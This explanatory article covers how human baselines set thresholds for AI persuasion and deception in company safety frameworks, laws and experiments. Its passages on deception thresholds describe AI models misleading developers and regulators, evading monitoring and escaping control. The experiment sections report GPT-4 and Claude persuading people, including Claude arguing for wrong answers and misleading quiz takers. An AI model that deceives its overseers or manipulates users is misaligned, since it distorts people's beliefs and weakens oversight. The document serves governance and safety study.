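# Human baselines for AI persuasion and deception thresholds

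## Thresholds, triggers and human baselines explained

Several companies that build large artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish safety policies that list dangerous abilities a system might acquire and commit the company to a response if it does. Some of these policies, and some proposals for halting the training of new AI systems, cover the ability to persuade or deceive people. They need a threshold for how much of that ability is too much. The threshold can be a quantity, such as a shift of a certain number of points on an opinion scale, or a comparison with people, such as being as persuasive as the average adult or a champion debater. A comparison requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a defined group of people on the same task as the AI. Whether a system has passed the threshold can depend entirely on who is in that group.

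### Thresholds and triggers

A threshold is a stated level of ability or behaviour at which a policy requires action. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to define such levels for severe risks. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) distinguish thresholds by what they measure: the computing power that went into a model, what the model can do, or the likelihood and severity of harm. A persuasion threshold usually measures what the model can do. Raman and colleagues describe ability as an imperfect proxy for harm, and say developers rely on it because nobody has dependable estimates of the harm itself.

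A trigger is a threshold that is meant to set off a specific action when crossed, such as a halt in training. Many thresholds have milder consequences, and Raman and colleagues expect some of those they propose to lead only to closer risk management. The planned response affects where a threshold should be set, since a false alarm that adds a few weeks of testing is easier to accept than one that stops a training run.

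An absolute threshold is a fixed level of effect, success or harm that doesn't depend on what people can do. A relative threshold is set by comparison with a human baseline, so it must specify both a group of people and a margin. Raman and colleagues advise staying well below human expert level, such as halfway to it, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. They also warn against comparing each new model with models already on the market instead of with humans. If every release may be slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger grows without any single release seeming like a large step.

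The Seoul commitments also call for thresholds that can be checked. Raman and colleagues add a practical test: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. A threshold of "more persuasive than humans" fails that test until whoever sets it specifies which people the model is compared with, on what task, and how persuasion is measured.

### Persuasion, deception and the difference between can and does

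Persuasion is broader than deception. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. It classes manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. For example, a fundraiser who quotes accurate figures about a charity persuades without deceiving anyone, while a seller who winds back a car's mileage counter deceives the buyer.

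Persuasion and deception need different tests. To measure persuasion, a researcher asks the persuadee (the person the persuader is trying to influence) for an opinion before and after the attempt and measures the change. This measure doesn't depend on whether the persuader's claims are true. To measure deception, the researcher also has to know what is true and whether the persuadee ended up believing something else. The human baseline can differ too. Persuasion tests compare the AI with human persuaders, while deception tests may instead use people as judges and measure how often they detect the lie.

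A second distinction, between capability and propensity, applies to both persuasion and deception. Capability is how well a model can persuade or deceive when it tries, and propensity is how often it deceives or manipulates. Akbulut and colleagues measured the two separately. They measured propensity by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, both when it was told to use such cues and when it was given only a hidden goal and told not to deceive. They measured capability by whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The number of cues did not consistently predict these changes, so a policy that limits one does not necessarily limit the other. For example, a model that lies rarely but convincingly would pass a propensity threshold but might fail a capability threshold.

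### Which people

Human baselines range from the performance of ordinary people to the best human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for comparing AI with human cognitive abilities, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, uses the best attempt at each task from a pool of 24 experienced researchers as its expert baseline.

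Researchers have drawn human baselines for persuasion from six kinds of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly all six in one series of experiments, so its recruits serve as examples.

| Group | How researchers choose it | Illustration from Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | From the general public, without regard to skill | 132 UK crowd workers (people who do small online jobs) on £12 an hour |
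| Paid laypeople | As above, with money riding on success | The same 132, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth |
| Tournament winners | By results in a contest on the same task | 87 of the best performers among 1,154 entrants |
| Professionals | By occupation | 19 canvassers, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations |
| Champions | By record in top-level competition | 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international event |
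| Best individual | By the highest single score | The top scorer among 275 laypeople and debaters |

Tournament winners, professionals and champions are all skilled humans, meaning people selected for proven persuasive ability or professional experience. These labels are imprecise. Only 4 of the 56 debaters were world champions, and "expert" can mean almost anything. Groups also differ in pay and preparation. The debaters earned £30 an hour and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, while the random laypeople did none. If debaters beat laypeople, some of the gap may be due to preparation. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, sets out what developers should report about a human baseline: how many people it included, what qualified them, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers can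 report the same details for persuasion tests.

The best individual is a difficult baseline to measure because the top score in a large group is partly luck. Suppose 100 persuaders all have the same true ability, worth 8 points on an opinion scale, and each one's measured score has a standard error of 3 points. On average, the highest of the 100 scores will be about 8 + 2.5 × 3 = 15.5 points, almost double anyone's true ability. A threshold set at the raw top score would therefore rise as researchers tested more people, even if the new people were no better than the earlier ones. Hackenburg and colleagues deal with this by pulling each person's estimate towards the group average before picking the highest.

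### Four ways to keep score

Recent experiments most often measure persuasion as a change in agreement relative to a control group. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a persuader, and rate it again; a control group does the same without the persuasion. If the first group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 40 to 42, the persuasive effect is (52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points. This is an average movement along the scale, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides. Everyone may have moved a little, or a few people a long way.

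The size of the effect also depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, while Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that leaned towards one side. Because those cards were also somewhat persuasive, the same model would be expected to show a smaller effect in the second study. An absolute threshold, such as ten points, therefore needs to specify the control condition.

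A head-to-head win rate is simpler. Researchers pair an AI's attempt with a human's on the same topic and count how often the AI's did better. If the AI wins 130 of 200 pairs, its win rate is 130 ÷ 200 = 65%. A rate of 50% would be a tie overall. The win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner did, so an AI that always wins narrowly still scores 100%.

Studies often report odds ratios when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a persuadee changed sides. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't. If an AI changes 20 minds in 100 and a person changes 10 in 100, the odds ratio is (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 2.25. Readers often take this to mean "2.25 times as many people", which is slightly wrong here (the AI changed twice as many) and can be badly wrong when success is common. If the AI changes 80 minds in 100 and the person changes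 60 in 100, the odds ratio is 2.67, though the AI changed only a third more minds.

An AI's percentile is the share of a human comparison group that it outperforms, so an AI that does better than 90 people out of 100 is at the 90th percentile. The group can consist of people or of the messages they wrote, and the two can give very different percentiles. Suppose one forum user has written 91 bad comments and nine others have written one excellent comment each. A middling AI comment beats 91 of the 100 comments, which puts it at the 91st percentile of comments, but it beats only 1 of the 10 people, which puts it at the 10th percentile of people.

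The other mistake is to confuse a high percentile with a high success rate. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users award a "delta" to comments that changed their view. The most successful version of the AI earned a delta for 18% of its comments, which placed it in the 99th percentile of users because most human comments there earn none.

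### The "Levels of AGI" bands

The Zurich researchers went on to describe that percentile as close to the thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. Their reference for this is Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by the next words of its title, "Levels of AGI". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and the paper grades progress towards it in five levels above "No AI":

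- Level 1, Emerging: equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso"): at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than every human.

Morris and colleagues take their percentiles among "skilled" adults, meaning those who possess the relevant skill at all. For example, they would judge English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. It is unclear how this applies to persuasion, which nearly every adult practises in some form. The skilled group could be all adults, regular contributors to a debating forum, or people who argue for a living, and the 99th percentile would differ for each. The paper also applies its definition inconsistently. It rates the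 image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but this is a comparison with the public, and a much lower bar than the Expert threshold of the 90th percentile of people who can draw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to settle claims about AGI, likewise finds that the step from percentiles to levels needs further specification.

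A bigger problem with using the bands as a danger mark for persuasion is that Morris and colleagues grade systems by breadth as well as by level. Their remark about existential risk concerns the top two levels of *general* systems, those that outperform people across a broad range of tasks. A system that reaches the 99th percentile at one thing, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, is Exceptional Narrow AI in their terms. They expect the risks from narrow systems at every level to come mostly from what people do with them. So a system with a very high percentile in persuasion alone does not reach the mark that the Zurich researchers cite. It may still be harmful, since the same paper lists targeted manipulation among the risks that arrive much earlier, once people start to use AI as a consultant.

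### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a model shifts opinion by 7 percentage points relative to a control group. On the same task, with the same control, a typical adult shifts it by 4 points and a champion debater by 10. The model would exceed a baseline set by the typical adult but not one set by the debater.

If the policy requires action once a model is as persuasive as a typical adult, the model has met the threshold, because its 7 points exceed the adult's 4. If the threshold is the champion's 10 points, the model falls 3 points short. If the threshold is set at half the champion's result as a safety margin, the model meets it with 2 points to spare. The model would also meet an absolute threshold of 6 points, but not one of 8.

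Measurement uncertainty can make it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the 95% confidence interval around the model's 7 points runs from 5 to 9. If the absolute threshold is 8, the best estimate is below it but the top of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues note that a developer could compare either the best estimate or the upper end with the threshold, and they recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold.

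## What published thresholds compare AI with

Most published thresholds for persuasion and deception don't specify a group of people to compare AI with. The main exception was OpenAI's first safety framework, but OpenAI removed its persuasion levels in 2025. The remaining thresholds mostly refer to an amount of harm, a rate of lying or a failure of oversight.

### OpenAI's four persuasion levels

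OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to track four kinds of catastrophic risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and model autonomy (a model's ability to act and survive without human help). OpenAI defined persuasive ability by the kind of human persuasive content that a model could "commoditize", or produce for almost nothing. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce everything up to its own level of skill at close to zero cost. OpenAI set four levels:

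- Low: about as persuasive as a low-quality article. OpenAI expected little effect from more of these, since they are already common and change few minds.
- Medium: about as persuasive as typical human-written content. OpenAI's examples are an opinion article from a reputable news source and a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual". It likened such a model to a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce, useful for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams.
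- High: about as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and so able to affect elections dramatically.
- Critical: persuasive enough to get "almost anyone" to act on a belief that conflicts with their "natural interest". OpenAI thought this would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

Low, Medium and High are relative thresholds, but only Medium refers to someone a researcher could easily recruit. The randomly assigned individual matches the random laypeople described in the previous section. The opinion article is a different standard because a professional or specialist usually writes it and an editor has worked on it. It is also a different medium, since readers can't ask questions as they read. A model could match the individual but not the article, or the reverse, and OpenAI didn't specify which would decide the level. To test its models, OpenAI used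 another comparison group, ranking the models' arguments by percentile against replies from ChangeMyView.

OpenAI didn't define "country-wide change agent" either. The phrase suggests a politician or campaigner who moves national opinion, and such people would be hard to recruit for a controlled experiment. Much of their influence also comes from fame, office or an organisation, none of which a model has in a chat window. An evaluator would have to decide whether to compare the model with the person's words alone or with everything the person achieves. Two evaluators could reasonably choose differently and reach different verdicts, so the High threshold does badly on the practical test that Raman and colleagues propose.

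OpenAI's levels don't include one for skilled humans, such as champion debaters and professional canvassers. These people are more persuasive than typical individuals, but few of them change a whole country. A model that outperformed all of them in conversation would clearly have reached Medium, but OpenAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it would also have reached High.

Critical is an absolute threshold. Its definition covers only how many people the model can convince and what it can convince them to do, so it would apply even if some people could already do the same. OpenAI calls this level "superhuman" in its explanation, but a model doesn't have to outperform any particular human to reach it. A shift in average agreement, even a very large one such as 30 points on a 100-point scale, couldn't show whether a model had reached Critical, because the definition requires nearly everyone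 to act, and to act against their own interest. OpenAI gave no figure for "almost anyone" and didn't define "natural interest". It described its levels from Medium to Critical, in all four categories, as speculative.

OpenAI promised to release only models that scored Medium or below, and to continue developing only models that scored High or below. Both rules used the score after safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model with High persuasive ability if its safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. OpenAI also planned to measure each model's ability without safeguards, by testing versions it had trained for the misuse in question.

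OpenAI counted its tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) as part of persuasion and set no separate levels for deception. A model could therefore reach any of the four persuasion levels by honest argument or by lying.

### Why OpenAI dropped the category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Persuasion isn't among its "research categories" either, which are possible sources of severe harm that don't yet qualify for tracking. OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels for every risk, saying they had played no operational part in its work. So even if OpenAI had kept tracking persuasion, the level that compared models with ordinary people would have disappeared.

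OpenAI's main reason was scope. The framework now covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
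- Severe: the harm is large enough to meet the definition.
- Net new: nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI stated that persuasion risks don't fit its criteria, without explaining which ones they fail. The last criterion is the most likely obstacle, since public opinion usually moves slowly and opponents have time to answer. But that objection isn't very strong, because people whose minds a model has changed may see nothing to put right, and a country can't easily rerun an election. The "net new" criterion is less of a problem. Human persuaders existed long before 2021, but the criterion takes account of scale and cost, and OpenAI was worried about cheap mass production in 2023.

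OpenAI also argued that many persuasion risks need a society-wide response, and cited its work on technical standards and state laws that help people trace where content came from. Within the company, it moved persuasion to the rules for its products. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists three of these: the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. None of these measures needs a human baseline, because a ban on political campaigning applies however persuasive a model is. For the same reason, none of them detects when a new model is far more persuasive than the last.

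Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected reactions for Fortune. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies giving a risk lower priority just as their systems approached it. But a safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, thought it reasonable to handle persuasion through terms of service. He pointed out that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

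In the same article, Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and other institutes, argued that OpenAI had ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI and to people in authoritarian states. In its 2023 levels, OpenAI specified whom the model should match as a persuader, but it didn't specify who was being persuaded, except for "almost anyone" at Critical. A model could be no better than a typical adult at persuading adults but much better at persuading twelve-year-olds.

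No 2026 revision appears to have restored the category. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 because one of its models might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks and another had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The announced changes covered monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes similar measures, such as isolating models from the internet during training.

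OpenAI does cover manipulation in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that its approach is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing beforehand.

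### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) introduced a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A Critical Capability Level is the level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. The April version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the same wording.

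A model reaches the level if its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The changes must come from people's exchanges with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect them to cause "additional" harm on a "severe scale".

This wording specifies no human baseline. Google DeepMind explains in a footnote that "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI, which already contains human persuaders, newspapers, advertising and call centres. If human fraudsters cost savers £1 billion a year and a model raised the total to £3 billion, the additional harm would be £2 billion, whether the model deceived people better than the fraudsters or only more cheaply. The threshold is therefore absolute in the sense used here, because it depends on a level of harm, not on whether the model outperforms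 anyone.

This threshold is imprecise. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and attaches no numbers to "substantially" or "severe scale". Its thresholds for other risks are also vague. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a team member at GovAI, an AI governance research group, argues that the company doesn't explain how "significant" harm differs in practice from "severe" harm in its levels for weapons.

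*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's research as nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in the UK, the US and India. In these studies, by Akbulut and colleagues, the comparison group read information cards instead of talking to a human persuader. The tests, like Google DeepMind's threshold, therefore include no measure of how well people manipulate. King also reports that success in one subject area did not predict success in another, and that the AI was least effective on health. These findings support the decision to refer to "identified" contexts, because a single manipulation score could hide the fact that a model is harmless on diet supplements but dangerous on investments.

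Google DeepMind can keep training a model that reaches the level, but it requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before releasing the model outside the company. It also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model. It decided against the most expensive security measures because manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself. OpenAI's old Critical level would have had a much bigger consequence, but a model would have needed much greater ability to reach it.

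Both companies allow comparisons with other AI systems. Google DeepMind may consider, when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether a rival's public model has the same ability and weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add less risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards for a tracked risk if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, establish that the overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer. These clauses don't change the thresholds, but they can change what happens after a model crosses one. They also raise the problem Raman and colleagues warned about, where each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

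### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Goldman and Kahn report that some Members of the European Parliament objected to a draft of the code that made it optional to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy.

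The final code requires signatories with the most capable models to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is more specific than either company's framework about who is being persuaded, but it sets no human baseline for the persuader and no level of ability that would require action.

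The code leaves signatories to define their own risk tiers. A developer could write a tier that compares its model with professional campaigners, or one based on the number of votes changed. OpenAI has so far put no tier in its published framework. A European regulator would therefore find no threshold for persuasion in either the code or the document OpenAI wrote to comply with it.

### Deception of developers and regulators

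Deception thresholds mostly concern a model that misleads the people responsible for controlling it. People usually appear in them as the targets of the deception, not as a standard of comparison.

An early example came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, proposed five red lines for AI. Four cover self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, and cyberattacks. The fifth is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. This threshold is absolute, so it applies even if a skilled con artist could fool the same regulators. It is also hard to enforce, because a model that has crossed it can mislead the people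 who would check.

OpenAI's 2025 framework treats this kind of deception as a research category called "Undermining Safeguards" and sets no threshold for it. The category matters only once a model reaches High or Critical for a tracked risk, when OpenAI must show that its safeguards would work despite any deceptive ability or propensity it has found in the model.

The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's framework for regulators compare a model's work, such as software projects, with that of expert humans, but they don't compare its ability to lie with a person's. A model in Tier 1 falls short of expert humans on complex tasks and deceives only in narrow situations when heavily prompted. In Tier 2 it is broadly equivalent to an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection by a variety of tests. In Tier 3 it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects, and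 monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI measures the deception against its own monitoring, and in one example against expert reviewers who fail to spot a hidden flaw in some code.

Google DeepMind sets its level in a similar way but without the experts. In 2025 it described two illustrative levels for models that might undermine human control. A model would reach the lower level when it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out a serious loss of control. It would reach the higher level if the company still could not rule this out while someone monitored the model's relevant outputs, including its written reasoning. The 2026 version turns the lower level into a formal one, which leads to regular risk assessments, and has no direct counterpart to the higher level. In their review, the GovAI team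 member calls the definition notably vague and says it's unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a binding law in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The threshold is based on behaviour, so a model that could deceive its developer but never did would not meet it. Developers must normally report an incident within 15 days, but they may continue training.

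SB 53 does refer to humans in its definition of catastrophic risk, but not to how well they perform. The definition includes conduct by an unsupervised model that would be a crime, such as extortion or theft, if a human did it, provided the consequences are large enough. OpenAI repeats this in its framework for regulators, with a minimum of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The human comparison determines only what kind of act counts, so a fraud by an AI that caused enough damage could qualify even if any competent human fraudster could have carried it out.

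xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has the only threshold in this group with a simple number. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it accepted a model for release if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a published test of honesty. The makers of MASK first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, and then put it under pressure to claim something else. They count it as dishonest if it contradicts its own belief, so an honest mistake is not a lie. On 1,000 such questions, a model that lied 499 times would pass and one that lied 500 times would fail. That is easy to check, but the test measures propensity, and it doesn't show whether anyone would believe the lies. xAI did not compare the rate with how often people lie under similar pressure.

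In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that sorts models into green, yellow and red zones for risks that include persuasion and manipulation. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk that the two organisations consider intolerable. Whether a threshold is absolute or relative depends on the test used to place a model in a zone.

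No international agreement in force appears to set a deception threshold. The Beijing red line comes closest in ambition, but its signatories were scientists and it binds no government. SB 53 applies only in California, and company frameworks are promises that the companies can rewrite, as OpenAI did with persuasion. The EU's AI Act applies across all member states and prohibits some manipulative and deceptive techniques that cause significant harm, but it sets no level of deceptive ability at which training or release must stop.

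### The thresholds by type

In this table, "mixed" means that a text combines a comparison with people and a condition that doesn't depend on what people can do.

| Text | Type | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023, persuasion | Mixed: Low to High relative, Critical absolute | Low-quality articles, typical writers and individuals, a country-wide change agent; nobody at Critical |
| OpenAI, 2025, persuasion | No threshold | – |
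| OpenAI, framework for regulators, manipulation | No tier set | – |
| OpenAI, framework for regulators, loss of control | Mixed | Expert humans for complex work; monitoring systems for deception |
| Google DeepMind, manipulation | Absolute | No human group; harm in a world without generative AI |
| Google DeepMind, stealth | Absolute | No human group; basic oversight |
| EU code of practice, manipulation | No level set | – |
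| Beijing red line, deception | Absolute | No human group; designers and regulators are the targets |
| SB 53, deception | Absolute | No human group; the developer is the target |
| xAI, dishonesty | Absolute | No human group; a fixed rate on MASK |

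## Controlled experiments against ordinary people

OpenAI's discarded Medium level used a randomly assigned individual as the human baseline, and several research teams have since tested models against roughly that baseline. Most of their human persuaders were crowd workers with no special skill in changing minds. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more persuasive than such people in live conversation, in at least some conditions. Yet reviews that pool many experiments find no overall difference between AI and human persuaders. The results conflict because the experiments differ in the age of the models, the format of the contest and the choice of human persuaders.

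### GPT-4 in a timed debate

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 adults in the United States through the crowd-work site Prolific between December 2023 and April 2024. Each had one online debate, against either another participant or GPT-4. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, and were then assigned a side at random. They had four minutes to make their case, three to answer their opponent and three to conclude, and then rated the proposition again.

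In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Salvi and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to use these details to choose more convincing arguments. They also sorted the propositions into three groups by how strongly people tend to feel about them, which gave 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 conditions with 50 debates in each.

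The baseline was a debate between two people without personal data. For every other kind of opponent, the researchers estimated how much the odds of agreeing with the opponent changed:

| Opponent | Personal data | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

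Only GPT-4 with personal data did reliably better than the human baseline. Without the data, GPT-4 could have been anywhere from slightly worse than a person to much better. The data did not measurably help people, perhaps because they had limited time to read and use it.

In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error in the original article's comparison of GPT-4 with and without personal data. The corrected estimate is that the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, which is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07 instead of 0.04). GPT-4 with personal data still beat these people. The original article concluded that the data made the difference, but the trial can't show how much of the lead came from the data and how much from GPT-4 itself.

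The human baseline was also weak. Participants earned a flat fee of about $3.15, with nothing extra for changing their opponent's mind, and many had to defend a position they didn't hold. To check whether insincerity explained the result, Salvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the opponents who agreed with the side they argued for. GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive, but so few debates remained that the interval ran from +6.2% to +367.3%.

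The human debaters didn't persuade people on average. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move away from their opponent's side and towards the one they had argued for, perhaps because arguing for a position can harden it. This is a bigger difficulty for anyone setting a threshold, because a model could be more persuasive than a person on this task while changing hardly any minds.

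About three quarters of the participants who debated GPT-4 identified it as an AI, and people who believed their opponent was an AI agreed with it more. This may be because conceding to a machine is less embarrassing, or because good arguments made participants think their opponent was an AI. When the researchers adjusted for these beliefs, GPT-4 with personal data kept most of its lead (+70.2%).

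### What an 81% rise in the odds means

The 81.2% figure is the rise in the odds of ending the debate above a given point on the agreement scale. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81% more people or won 81% of its debates. Suppose 30 in 100 people who debate a human end above the midpoint, which gives odds of 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43. GPT-4 with personal data would raise the odds to 0.43 × 1.812 = 0.78, or 44 people in 100 (0.78 ÷ 1.78 = 0.44). That is 14 more people in every 100, an increase of just under half.

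Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This figure matches the odds, since 1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644, but it leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a five-point scale. If 40 of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would win 64.4% of the other 60, or about 39, so its win rate over all 100 would be about 39%. A policy that required action at a win rate of 60% would then apply if ties were left out, but not if they were included in the total.

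The researchers also ran a simpler regression, which they consider less suitable for a five-point scale but easier to interpret. It estimated that GPT-4 with personal data moved participants 0.36 points further than a human did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60. That is about 9% of the four points between the ends of the scale.

### Paying both sides

People might persuade better with money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, tested this with a quiz in which both the persuader and the quiz taker could earn money by doing well. They recruited 1,242 people on Prolific and assigned 888 to take the quiz and 354 to persuade. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 with Anthropic's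 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one, chosen at random, so the design measured honest persuasion and deception in the same conversations. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

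Liu and colleagues counted how often quiz takers complied, meaning that they chose the answer the persuader argued for:

| Persuader argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Gap in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either answer | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

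Compliance rates overstate the persuaders' influence, because quiz takers who ignored the persuader would still comply whenever they already preferred that answer. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Without any persuasion, people would therefore comply about 70% of the time with an honest persuader and 30% of the time with a deceptive one, or about half the time overall. That 50% is the baseline for judging the paid humans' 59.9% compliance rate.

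Comparison with the group working alone gives a cleaner measure of the persuasive effect. Honest human persuaders raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points, and Claude raised it by 12.2. When arguing for wrong answers, humans with a financial reason to mislead lowered accuracy by 7.8 points, and Claude lowered it by 15.1, nearly twice as much. Claude's lead may be larger in deception partly because quiz takers who start at 70% can gain at most 30 points but can lose 70.

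Claude misled people more often than paid laypeople did, but still less than half the time. It would therefore have met a threshold set at the laypeople's level, but not one that required it to mislead people more often than not. Its safety training didn't stop it from arguing for false answers when instructed to, so the experiment measured something close to its usable ability to deceive.

Despite the bonus, the human persuaders typed an average of only 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Length can't be the whole explanation for an AI's lead, because GPT-4 wrote less than its human opponents in the debate trial, where it was told to keep to a sentence or two per stage. Liu and colleagues looked for other explanations and found that Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "definitely". In their statistical model, these words accounted for about 1.5 points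 of Claude's lead. This is only a correlation, and such words may go along with some other feature of Claude's writing.

Neither experiment varied the persuaders' pay at random, so neither can show how much a bonus improves the human baseline. The quiz shows only that a bonus was not enough for ordinary people to catch up with Claude. (Hackenburg and colleagues later tested laypeople both with and without one.)

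### DeepSeek and the fading lead

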